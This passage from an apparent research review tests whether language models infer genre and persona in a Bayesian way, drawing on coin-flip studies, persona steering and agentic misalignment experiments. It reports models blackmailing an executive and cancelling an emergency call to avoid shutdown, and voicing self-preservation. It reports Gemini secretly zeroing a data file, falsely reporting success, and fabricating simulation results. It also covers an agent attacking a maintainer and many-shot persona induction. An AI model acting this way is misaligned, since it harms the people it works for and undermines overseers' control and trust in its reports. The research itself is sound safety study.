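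Stories are a different kind of data because the order of events matters. A good reader expects different things on the second page of a thriller than on the last, so a good model of fiction would not have the martingale property for its next word. The failures that Falck and colleagues found therefore bear only indirectly on genre inference. They make it less plausible that a model keeps an accurate running score over many pages, but they don't test any score for the type of document.

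A version of the test could apply to stories if it tracked the probability of the genre. A text's genre stays fixed while someone reads it, so a coherent reader who gives "thriller" a probability of 30% should not expect further reading to raise or lower that probability on average. If she could predict the direction of her next revision, she should have made it already. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this principle to test models by fitting a straight line to their revisions as a function of their initial beliefs. For a Bayesian the slope is zero, and any other slope means that the old belief partly predicts the change. Researchers could run the same calculation on a model's stated probability that a text is fiction.

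Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, object that tasks like random number generation are too artificial to reveal much about ordinary use. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answer the same multiple-choice question many times within one output, one letter per line. Because there were so few possible answers, they could read the exact probability of each one at every step. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Drawing five answers independently from the model beforehand and adding them to the prompt removed most of the early shift.

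Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's answers settle because its past answers give it information about its own uncertainty. A model that copied the proportions of its earlier answers would settle too, and they acknowledge that steady averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. The early drift may matter more for persona shifts. A chatbot's replies also become part of its context, so its character could change over the first few turns without new information from the user.

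### Coins that change and patterns that repeat

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested how models combine a prior with evidence by asking several open models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", in 50 different wordings. Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt barely helped models without instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow requests), which generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias. Showing these models example tosses helped more. Three tosses noticeably improved their forecasts, though even 100 did not bring the forecasts fully into line with the coin's bias.

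The researchers then changed the coin halfway through. The first 50 tosses came from a coin with a 75% chance of heads, and the next 50 from one with a 25% chance. An exact Bayesian who assumes a single coin keeps a running count of heads and tails and gives every toss equal weight, which didn't fit the models' forecasts. A modified version that multiplies both counts by a constant factor below 1 before adding each new toss, so that older tosses count less, fitted much better. The factor was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a toss ten places back counts about 28% as much as the latest one. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model it was 0.47, so a toss ten places back counts less than a tenth of a percent as much.

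Gupta and colleagues conclude that models update in a broadly Bayesian way but start from poor priors. That seems too favorable a description of a model whose forecast depends almost entirely on the last few tosses. Forgetting earlier tosses is reasonable if the coin might change, though, and in this experiment it did. They also suggest that instruction tuning generally shortens a model's memory, but their table compares only three models before and after tuning. The discount factor fell for Llama and Gemma, meaning shorter memory, but rose from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral.

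The small networks that Feder and Urbanke trained on unchanging rules kept using old evidence long after it had stopped being relevant. If large models instead give old evidence less weight, a page of routine server logs could make a model stop treating its context as a thriller much sooner than exact Bayesian updating implies. A few ominous sentences at the end of a long, ordinary document could also make it start treating the document as one.

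Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, came closer to testing inference about types, such as genres, rather than numbers, such as a coin's bias. They showed GPT-3.5 a list of tosses that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced it. The model put high probability on "random" when the list was short, but switched quickly to high confidence in "non-random" beyond a certain length. That length varied across the nine patterns they tried, but the switch appeared in all of them.

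In another task the model had to continue the list of tosses. Only 3 of the 64 possible six-toss continuations fit a three-toss pattern. As the list grew, one version of GPT-3.5 went from spreading its probability widely to putting nearly all of it on those three. An older version shifted more gradually on longer patterns and never became as certain.

They interpret the sharp switches as model selection, in which the network commits to its single most probable hypothesis, rather than model averaging, in which every hypothesis contributes according to its weight. This is doubtful because a model that averaged correctly would also switch within a few tosses. A fixed pattern predicts each toss with near certainty and a fair coin predicts it with probability one half, so every toss that fits the pattern doubles the odds on the pattern. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, the pattern has a probability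 of 11% after seven such tosses, 51% after ten and 89% after thirteen. A sharp curve therefore can't show whether a network selects or averages.

In the same experiments, when the prompt described a coin with a 50% chance of tails, GPT-3.5 and later models mostly alternated heads and tails. At 49% or 51% they did not. Sensible inference about a coin would not change that much between 49% and 50%. The phrase "50%" probably calls up a familiar kind of text through word association, a simpler mechanism than weighing evidence.

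### Larger and newer models

Larger models follow Bayes' rule more closely in some tests but not in others. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduces a score for how closely changes in a model's stated probabilities follow Bayes' theorem, and reports that larger and more capable pretrained models score better. Gupta and colleagues compared models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters within one family and found that the larger ones handled coin tosses no better.

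*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters over long conversations. In its coin task, the model saw one toss per turn for 100 turns. Small models' forecasts stayed too close to 50%. Larger models told biased coins apart more clearly but often overshot, pushing their forecasts towards 0% or 100% when the exact answer was well short of either. Smaller models could also give noticeably different forecasts for the same tosses depending on whether they arrived one at a time or in a single prompt, although Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way.

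Their second task has the same structure as genre inference. A model reads a person's ratings of 50 films with the titles hidden, works out which of four types of viewer the person is, and predicts their rating of another film. The viewer type corresponds to the genre, and the predicted rating to the next line of text. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. The benchmark somewhat favours the exact calculation, which uses the full range of ratings for each type, while the models saw only averages. Even so, the hypothesis assumes that models both infer the genre and weight their predictions accordingly, and the result suggests that the first can happen without the second. A model could recognise a thriller and still not give the right weight to a thriller's typical continuations.

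In a third task, simulated patients differed in style, describing their symptoms accurately, exaggerating them or playing them down. The model had to judge how urgent each case was, and the correct answer depended only on the illness. Larger models recognised the styles more reliably, but models in general still tended to rate moderately urgent cases at one extreme or the other. They also judged urgency less well when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the evidence.

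Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that whether a model updates as Bayes' rule says depends on whether it may write out its working before it answers, which developers call reasoning. They used two games. In one, the model identifies an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions, and the researchers compare its probabilities with those Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates of how well each animal fits each answer. In the other, the model identifies one of eight invented proteins from experimental results, and the prompt includes every probability it needs.

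Without reasoning, all five open models tested diverged from Bayes' rule after a few pieces of evidence, and ended up giving the true answer over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian player did. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact answer in the protein game, and one, Gemma-4-31B, stayed mostly consistent through ten questions about animals. In a harder protein game that has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could execute code, it ran the simulations and matched the ideal player.

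The results with reasoning show that these models can apply Bayes' rule in written steps. The genre-inference hypothesis requires the inference to happen inside the network as it predicts the next word. The results without reasoning are a closer test of that, and they are poor. But these games require precise arithmetic on unfamiliar probabilities, and pretraining gives a model far more practice at telling a thriller from a support chat. Failure at the protein game is therefore only moderate evidence against genre inference.

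Filbry and colleagues also describe a finding by Chlon and others that models are Bayesian only on average across different orderings of the same context. If so, a curve fitted to many conversations could be accurate on average but predict any single conversation badly.

### Examples of a persona

Bigelow and colleagues studied how many examples it takes to make a model answer as a different persona. They used five personas, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each. The personas represent psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona's answer is "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always giving the same answer.

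The prompt contained up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would, followed by a new question from the same set. For each number of examples, Bigelow and colleagues drew 100 random sequences and averaged the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B. As examples were added, the probability started low, rose steeply over a fairly narrow range and levelled off near 100%. The test questions were not among the examples, so the model must have picked up something general about how the persona answers.

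They combined this with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs, without changing its weights. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each with its own activations. The experimenter records the activations at one layer for questions followed by the persona's answer, does the same for the opposite answer, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a list of numbers called a steering vector. The experimenter multiplies it by a strength m and adds it to the activations at that layer each time the model runs. A positive m pushes the model towards the persona and a negative m pushes it away. Persona vectors, which researchers use to monitor character traits, are built with similar methods.

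Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change of prior. If the model's log-odds on a persona are a weighted sum of its activations, and the weights match the steering vector d, then adding m × d to the activations raises the log-odds by m times the squared length of d. This increase is the same whatever the prompt contains, just as a prior is the same whatever evidence follows. Calling it a prior is partly a convention, because a constant piece of evidence would have the same effect on the sum. The testable claim is that the effects of steering and of examples in the prompt add together in log-odds.

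### The fitted model

Their full formula adds a steering term to the one for examples alone:

log-odds of the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

In the new term, a is the effect of one unit of steering strength m. As in the shorter formula, N is the number of examples, b the starting log-odds and γ the strength of the evidence. The exponent c becomes 1−α, where α is the discount on later examples. If α is 0.3, the tenth example adds about 36% as much as the first, and the hundredth about 18% as much.

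The probability of the persona's answer is the sigmoid of the log-odds:

σ(log-odds) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

An intermediate equation in the paper has a minus sign in front of the log-odds. This must be a mistake, since it would make the persona less probable as examples accumulate, which contradicts the paper's results.

Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point, now with steering included:

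N* = [−(a × m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In an invented example with b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.3, the crossover N* without steering is 5^(1/0.7), or almost exactly 10 examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers the base from 5 to 3.75 and the crossover to 6.6, or about 7 examples. Steering that subtracts 1 raises the crossover to about 14.

| Examples in the prompt | Steering worth −1 | No steering | Steering worth +1 |
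|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 7% | 18% | 37% |
| 10 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 20 | 82% | 93% | 97% |

Steering at +1 adds about 3 percentage points with no examples and 23 with ten. Long runs of examples can weaken a model's safeguards, so predicting the number of examples at which behavior changes quickly has some practical value.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each persona and model, using 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. To test the fit, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing values. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 on average across the five personas, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. Both correlations were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B,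 while Qwen-2.5-7B had 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.91 for the crossovers. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 for the probabilities, but it adopted the personas after only a few examples.

The formula also worked, though less well, for traits that models readily claim, such as an interest in science (a correlation of 0.87). It worked for a task with no persona, learning swapped labels for the mood of financial news, with a correlation of 0.96. This suggests that the formula describes learning from examples in general rather than something specific to characters.

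### What a good fit can establish

The most persuasive result is that, when the learning curve is plotted against N^(1−α), steering shifts it left or right without changing its shape. The Bayesian account predicts this for any change of prior, and the same four parameters have to fit every combination of steering and examples for a given persona. If the effects of steering and examples did not add, a formula in which the effect of steering depended on the number of examples would have fitted better.

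The sigmoid shape is much weaker evidence. When a network chooses between two answers, it uses this same function to turn the difference between their scores into a probability, whatever it computed beforehand. The formula's substantive claims are that the difference grows as a power of N and that steering adds a constant to it. But adding a small vector to the activations will shift the scores by a roughly constant amount in many networks, including ones that represent no beliefs about personas. The correlations are also a lenient test, because the probability stays near 100% over long stretches of the data and any curve that switched in about the right place would score well. The crossover points test the formula more strictly.

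The constant b is estimated from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Bigelow and colleagues had no independent measure of how probable a model considers a narcissist before it reads anything, so the fit can't confirm that b is a prior. The discount α is also based on observed behaviour. A simple Bayesian model that treated the examples as independent would give each one equal weight. Bigelow and colleagues add the discount because earlier studies found that models learn from examples at a slowing rate, which could come from correlated evidence, fading memory like that in the coin experiments, or something else.

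The averaged curve also doesn't show whether the model shifts gradually or abruptly within a single conversation. If the model switched abruptly in each of the 100 sequences, but after a different number of examples each time, the average would still rise smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues say that their formula fits averages better than raw data, and compare this with human judgements, which can be close to optimal in aggregate but poor individually.

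The formula also holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the range is about −3 to 3 on the first three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 on the other two. Beyond certain strengths, which vary by persona, the model's answers drift towards 50%, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini.

The larger gap for genre inference is in the experiment's design. Every concept is binary, a persona or its absence, whereas a model reading a story would have to weigh many genres and roles at once. The prompts are all chats of yes-or-no questions, so the type of document never varies. The test question always concerns the trait the examples showed, so the experiment can't show whether a model that has learned to answer as a narcissist would also resist being shut down.

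An experimenter could adapt the design by replacing the steering vector with a line of text, such as a heading that labels the text a thriller, and having the model write free replies instead of "yes" or "no". If naming the genre changes the prior, the heading should add the same amount to the log-odds after two examples as after twenty.

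## Experiments on agents: changing the story around a harmful choice

Bigelow and colleagues measured persona shifts in answers to yes-or-no questions. Other researchers have tested agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent can take a harmful action, not just agree with a harmful statement. Experimenters can also rewrite the story around the choice to see what changes the agent's behavior.

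### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on agentic misalignment, its term for an AI agent turning against the organisation it works for to avoid replacement or achieve a goal. The first runs, as Willison recounts in *Agentic Misalignment*, put Claude Sonnet 3.6 in charge of email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. The model reads that the company will soon shut it down and install another system, and that the executive behind the replacement is having an affair. In some versions the prompt gives the model the goal of serving American interests, which the new system would not share. Nobody tells the model to threaten anyone, but threatening to reveal the affair might stop the shutdown.

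Anthropic tested 16 models. In a second scenario, a model under threat could leak sensitive company information. In a third, which Anthropic labelled highly unrealistic, the executive is stuck in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will soon kill him. An automatic system is about to call the emergency services, and the model has a tool that cancels the call. The table gives the results for the five models in Anthropic's main blackmail chart, and each figure is based on 100 runs.

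| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Some other models behaved very differently in the server-room scenario. Claude Sonnet 3.6 cancelled the call in 93% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22%, GPT-4.5 Preview in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. Developers presumably pretrain their models on broadly similar text, so fiction about AI characters can't explain such a wide gap by itself. Differences in post-training are a likelier cause, though a defender of genre inference could describe these as differences in how strongly each model expects to be the Assistant.

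Anthropic also ran a control in which the models had no reason to want the executive dead. It excluded from the results every model that cancelled the call in more than 1% of control runs, so the ten remaining models almost never cancelled it when the story had only a dying man and a countdown. This counts against the crudest form of genre inference, in which a model recognises a thriller and supplies a grim event. It fits a model that simply looks for a way to reach its goal. It also fits the two-level version of the hypothesis, because the AI is not a villain in a plot where it has no motive.

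Anthropic's researchers had deliberately closed off every harmless way for the models to reach their goals, and they reported that models generally preferred an ethical route when one existed. They also cautioned that their prompts put many important facts right next to each other, which may have made the harmful options unusually salient and created a "Chekhov's gun" effect. The playwright Anton Chekhov advised that a gun on stage in the first act should go off later, and a model affected in this way would use the affair because it was in the emails.

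For example, the server-room alert lists the oxygen level (15.4%), the temperature (67°C), an electromagnetic lock, three failed attempts to leave and the code that cancels the rescue, with 30 seconds to go before the call. Nearly everything in the alert matters to the plot, whereas real logs contain mostly irrelevant details. By Bayes' rule, this density of relevant details should be strong evidence of fiction.

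But every detail also matters in an exam question or a philosopher's thought experiment. One critic compared the scenario to a trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. On this view, the model recognises a thought experiment whose author has made blackmail as appealing as possible, and it answers as many sane people would. A thriller and an ethics puzzle can contain the same facts, so the high blackmail rates do not show which one the models were continuing, if either.

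The vividness was partly intentional. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team telling the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was for policymakers and needed results "visceral enough to land with people". That is a reasonable aim, but material that affects people this way probably resembles fiction more than office email does.

### When the model says the situation is real

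Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed far more often when its written reasoning stated that the scenario was a real deployment than when it stated that the scenario was a test. If the model were knowingly playing along with a story, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought the scenario was fictional.

This is good evidence against the idea that the model blackmails because it recognises a fiction and treats the blackmail as a harmless performance. If that were the reason, the model would behave worst when it said that the scene was staged.

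Genre inference doesn't depend on that reading, because it concerns the kind of text the model is continuing, not what the model believes is at stake. Characters in thrillers treat the events around them as real, so "this is a real deployment" could be the villain's line. "This looks like a test" belongs in the transcript of a safety evaluation, where the AI usually behaves well. However, this explanation adds safety evaluations as a document type only after the result was known, so the finding neither supports nor refutes the hypothesis.

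The comparison also has a weakness, because it groups runs by what the model happened to write. Suppose that in half of 100 runs the model voices a dramatic character, which calls the situation real 90% of the time and blackmails 60% of the time. In the other half it voices a cautious assistant, which calls the situation real 30% of the time and blackmails 5% of the time. Suppose also that within each half, calling the situation real has no effect on whether the model blackmails. The runs that call the situation real would still show blackmail 46% of the time, and the others only 12%, because the statement is evidence of which character is speaking.

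Ordinary training could produce the same pattern. Developers reward good behaviour in exercises that often look like tests, so a model might learn to be careful when a prompt resembles a test, even if it has no expectations about fiction. To find out whether the model's statement that a scenario is real or a test affects its behaviour, an experimenter could randomly choose which of the two to write into its reasoning, then let it continue.

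### The dramatic-story explanation and the name swap

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes of the blackmail results. Anthropic's behavioural training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, lessons from other parts of training might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left gaps. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tool use, so reading a company's email as an agent was unfamiliar to the model. They think it therefore continued the prompt as a dramatic story.

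There is fairly good evidence that good behaviour learned in one format carries over only partly to another. When Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of their safety training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off. They also added tool definitions and more varied opening instructions to the chat exercises used in training. Although the tools were of no use in those exercises, the model improved faster on tests that offered it a tempting chance to misbehave.

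A model that had never learned how an agent should behave might misbehave even in an ordinary office with no dramatic story, so a gap in safety training is a separate explanation. The evidence for the story part of the explanation comes mainly from the name-swap test and from training on stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced misbehaviour.

In that test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less often when the AI in the cancer-research scenario was called Claude than under other names, though still quite often. In the two-level formula, a name is evidence about the speaker, so a model that has learned that Claude behaves well should give the villain's part a lower probability when the speaker is called Claude. But post-training could also have made the word "Claude" a direct trigger for good conduct, without any inference about who is speaking. Repeating the name swap in versions of the scenario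 with more and fewer dramatic cues could help test the Bayesian reading. If the name is evidence about the speaker, it should multiply the odds of the villain's part by about the same factor in each version. A fixed factor would also be compatible with a trigger whose effect adds to that of other cues, so the test could more easily count against the Bayesian reading than confirm it.

The rate of misbehaviour under the name Claude matters as much as the difference between the names. If the trained character were fully in control whenever its name appeared, misbehaviour under that name should have been rare, but it was not. Either the name was too weak a cue to outweigh the rest of the prompt, or the Claude character itself was capable of sabotage in this situation.

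A model will readily adopt a new name. In a separate experiment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist took the prompt from Anthropic's chat website and changed every "Claude" to "Clonge". The model then called itself Clonge, claimed that Anthropic had given it this name and described itself as part of a Clonge 4 series. The agents in Anthropic's scenarios were also given a different name, Alex. In one of the rare runs where GPT-4.5 cancelled the emergency call, its reasoning mentioned "securing Alex", which is the sort of language a narrator would use about someone else, though one phrase is weak evidence.

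The name-swap result also does not show which stories the model draws on. Kutasov and colleagues point to science fiction, in which AIs often behave badly. But pretraining text also contains many stories in which one person blackmails another, and the model could be playing a disgruntled employee. One could test this by replacing the AI with a human office worker who is about to lose his job and asking the model to continue the story. If the worker makes threats just as often, stereotypes about AI explain little of the original result.

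The models' written reasoning doesn't mention stories. In the examples that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model reasons that its primary goal is to serve American interests, that a shutdown would prevent this and that it therefore needs leverage over the executive. It writes that this could count as blackmail and calls it an "ethical gray area". The reasoning looks like simple pursuit of the goal in the prompt, but a machine in a thriller would reason the same way, and models also blackmailed in versions without the goal of serving American interests.

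### More realistic scenarios

Before the Clonge experiment, nostalgebraist criticised the blackmail scenario as bizarre. He mainly objected that Anthropic had not explained what real situation it represented, or why the model's behaviour would be harmful there. He then wrote three versions that he found more believable and ran Claude Opus 4 ten times on each.

He started from a version of the scenario in which the AI's goals did not conflict with its replacement's. In his versions, the company was moving one feature of its product from Claude Opus 4 to OpenAI's o3, a change that real employees might discuss in much the same way. He removed reasonable grounds for objection, such as a rushed timeline, and made the staff more professional. He also changed the surname of the executive's lover, because the model often guessed that she was related to the chief executive and treated the situation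 as more suspicious. Two of his three versions included the affair.

The model blackmailed someone in one of the 30 runs, though nostalgebraist said he might have missed one or two veiled attempts. Only 20 of the runs included the affair, the obvious material for blackmail. He also suspected that his rewriting had made it less clear that nobody else was available to decide, which would give the model less reason to threaten this particular man.

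But the model accepted the change without resistance in only about half of the runs. In others it told colleagues about the affair or invented technical problems to argue that the switch was unsafe. Its reasoning almost always described the move to o3 as something like its own death. It repeatedly used the phrase "existential threat" and in one run referred to an "inherent drive for survival".

These results surprised nostalgebraist more than Anthropic's had. In his experience, Claude would play along with almost any persona or plot a prompt suggested, so he had expected it to blackmail people in a story clearly heading that way. He wrote his own versions to evoke the ordinary Claude character. When talk of death and survival appeared anyway, he could no longer think of a dramatic role or plot that the prompt might have set up.

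He had two suggestions. The first was that his emails were still unusually focused. They were mostly about an AI that learns of its own shutdown, so the model might treat a dramatic reaction as what the text was building up to. This is a weaker form of the narrative explanation, in which the plot comes from what the emails leave out.

His second suggestion was a passage in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, that told the model to analyse its situation and "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". He deleted this and related text from one of the versions with the affair and ran it ten more times. The self-preservation reasoning no longer appeared in any of them. The model either did nothing or emailed someone with worries about a possible scam or the executive's state of mind. But when he deleted the same text from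 Anthropic's original scenario, the model still resorted to blackmail.

Ten clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%, so the passage may not account for all of the effect. The contrast between the two scenarios is also less strange than it looks, because the same cue can change the rate a lot in one prompt and only a little in another. Suppose the passage multiplies the odds of self-protective behaviour by 12. If the odds with the passage are even in nostalgebraist's version, they fall to 1 to 12 without it, a probability of about 8%. At that rate, ten runs in a row would be clean about 45% of the time. If the odds in the original scenario start at 24 to 1, or 96%, removing the passage still leaves them at 2 to 1, or 67%.

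The genre-inference hypothesis predicts this arithmetic, but the same arithmetic holds for any cues whose effects add up in log-odds. The passage could be a clue that the text is a story about a self-protective machine. It is also an instruction to think about threats to the model's goals, and the model may simply be following it. Nostalgebraist wondered whether Anthropic had used similar instructions somewhere in post-training, which would make the passage a learned trigger. He then noted that other developers' models had behaved similarly in Anthropic's tests, so the cause might not be specific to Claude.

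Two commenters disagreed about how much the wording explains. One suggested that the passage closely matches a familiar story in AI safety writing, in which a machine protects itself because it can't achieve its goals if someone switches it off. This commenter thought the passage amounted to telling the model to let nothing stop it. The other replied that the passage and that instruction don't mean the same thing, but agreed it was unsurprising that they evoke similar behaviour. If the first commenter is right, AI safety essays would count as a genre just as thrillers do, and the model could have learned this role from people warning against it.

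Anthropic had similarly warned users in the Claude 4 system card, its safety report on those models, to be careful with instructions that invite "high-agency behavior" in ethically doubtful contexts, as Willison notes. After his deletion test, nostalgebraist wrote that he had not previously understood how serious that warning was.

### The argument over realism

Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the work, had defended it before nostalgebraist posted his versions. He agreed that the settings were unrealistic, but wrote that the aim was to prove that a model will, in some situations, do something as bad as blackmail without being instructed to and despite training against it. He described the research as a gradual search for the most realistic settings in which models misbehave.

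He also largely accepted the narrative explanation. He thought much of the behaviour almost certainly comes from the underlying predictor, which continues the text as if it were from the internet and may often treat the scenario as fiction. But he argued that this is true of everything a model does and doesn't excuse blackmail. He asked how sure the critics were that a model never treats ordinary use as fiction.

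His argument makes the narrative explanation less informative. If prediction underlies all of a model's behaviour, prediction alone does not explain why one prompt produces blackmail and another doesn't. To explain that, the hypothesis has to identify the features of a prompt that make it look like fiction. His argument also makes the hypothesis more important for safety, because if models do sometimes treat ordinary work as fiction, the distinction between a contrived test and a real task matters less than the critics assumed.

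*AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* argues that deployed systems also run in strange conditions, because of common prompting techniques and because of choices and bugs in the software around the model. A public incident that nobody had designed as an experiment supports this. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe an autonomous agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

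Other commenters objected that the behaviour might be defensible. The Anthropic side replied that in the versions without a goal conflict, the model blackmailed someone purely to stay online, with no higher purpose to justify it. Those versions also bear on genre inference, because a model that simply pursued the goal in its prompt would have had less reason to resist being taken offline. The survival motive therefore has to come from somewhere else, possibly from fiction or from the many human writings that treat death as something to avoid.

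Another critic doubted that outsiders could learn much from any of these experiments, because companies keep their training methods secret. Without knowing what a developer tried to teach a model, an outsider can't tell whether a behaviour came from that teaching or from a gap in it. This applies to the deletion test, where the difference between a genre clue and a learned trigger depends on the training data.

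### The missing experiment

A search found no controlled study that varied genre cues while keeping the facts and incentives fixed. Kutasov and colleagues changed the speaker's name, and Anthropic's server-room control removed the motive. The versions by nostalgebraist changed the setting, the characters' conduct and the AI's identity together, so the effect of each is unknown.

A better experiment would keep the replacement, the affair, the deadline and the available tools the same but vary the genre. One prompt would read like a thriller, another like a plain log of office messages and a third like a case study from a business-ethics textbook. Genre inference predicts that blackmail should be most common in the thriller, whereas a model that only pursues its goal should blackmail at about the same rate in all three. The prompts would also need the same number of irrelevant emails, because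 the key facts would otherwise be harder to notice in the office log than in the thriller.

The experiment would be more informative if it also varied the incentives independently. In half of the prompts the executive could stop the replacement, and in the other half the decision would be final. A model imitating a thriller villain might make threats even when they could achieve nothing, while a model looking for effective means would not.

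Someone in the online discussion sketched another useful series of prompts, though to explore when blackmail by a fictional character becomes unacceptable. The user first asks Claude what Hrothgar, a dwarf king in a fantasy, is likely to do to the prince of the elves. Next, the user asks the model to continue the dialogue, then tells it "You are Hrothgar". After that, the model is cast as the AI on a spaceship to Jupiter, then as Alex at Summit Bridge, and finally as Claude with access to Anthropic's own email. An experimenter who kept the stakes equal at every step could see whether the blackmail rate falls gradually as the fiction becomes less obvious or drops sharply at some point, such as when the name Claude appears.

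### Newer models

In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed in Anthropic's evaluation, while earlier models had done so in up to 96% of runs.

This is weaker evidence about genre inference than it may appear, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar in structure to the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training, so it may have learned to handle one kind of scenario without changing what it would do in other dramatic situations. Later models' pretraining text could also have included descriptions of the Summit Bridge scenario. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models that finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenario.

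Lynch and colleagues tested newer models from six developers on new scenarios. Each frequency they report is based on 20 runs per model. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. According to the prompt, it has worked there for two months and has become the team's technical lead in practice. Saved messages show that it has twice objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, and that the project lead responded by restricting its right to post.

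In the run described in most detail, the model secretly replaced a data file with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect. It then reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions. It interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 did anything covert, and only once.

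Lynch and colleagues describe Gemini as reconstructing its earlier persona from the workspace. The context clearly supplied a character, with a history and a grievance that did not come from the model's training. But the character is a researcher who resists an experiment on ethical grounds, so neither the rogue-AI thriller genre nor a general expectation that fictional machines are evil explains the case well. The messages contained both a reason to interfere and the role of a researcher who would do so.

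The scenario also provides more evidence on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but there was nothing like the large difference that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.

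In another scenario, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a fictional founder who is closing his company and hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, it deleted the payment from the records when he asked. In another, it refused to send investors his misleading figures. In a third, it leaked the facts to the lawyer handling the closure and later warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. An AI program plays the other people in these tests, so the conversations varied, but the basic story was the same. All three behaviors could come from a model that had settled on a single genre but held several possible roles for the speaker, or from a model with no stable policy for dealing with fraud.

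The frequencies are hard to compare across models because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced interesting failures and refined the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a low rate may not have been tested on the version of the story that would lead it to misbehave.

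## Experiments on fiction and role-play: how closely models follow genre and character

Fiction is well suited to testing the genre-inference hypothesis because a story usually has a recognisable genre, established characters and an ending that its author has already written. The hypothesis requires a model to recognise the genre of the text it is reading and to follow that genre's conventions in what it writes next. Researchers have studied these two requirements separately. They have also measured how much of a character's behaviour comes from the persona in the prompt and how much the model would have shown without it.

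### Programming problems retold as stories

*StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) tested whether models solve programming problems better when the problems are told as stories. One model read each problem, chose a suitable type of algorithm and a genre, and rewrote the problem as a story that kept its rules and examples. A solver, which could be the same model, then wrote the code. It made ten attempts per problem from five stories, using each story once alone and once alongside the original wording. As a baseline, it made ten attempts from the original wording only. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt passed every test.

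Across 11 models and three sets of problems, the stories raised the share of problems solved by about 7 percentage points on average, a relative gain of 18.7%. On difficult competition problems, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from solving 60% to about 68%.

Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini chose "Fantasy Adventure" most often, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "Mathematical Mystery" most often. Jang and colleagues then had Gemini write the stories in 20 unsuitable genres, including a tax return, a eulogy, a gravestone inscription and the court transcript of an extortion case. Gemini solved fewer problems with these than with the genres it had chosen. They plot the drop as curves but don't report its size as a number.

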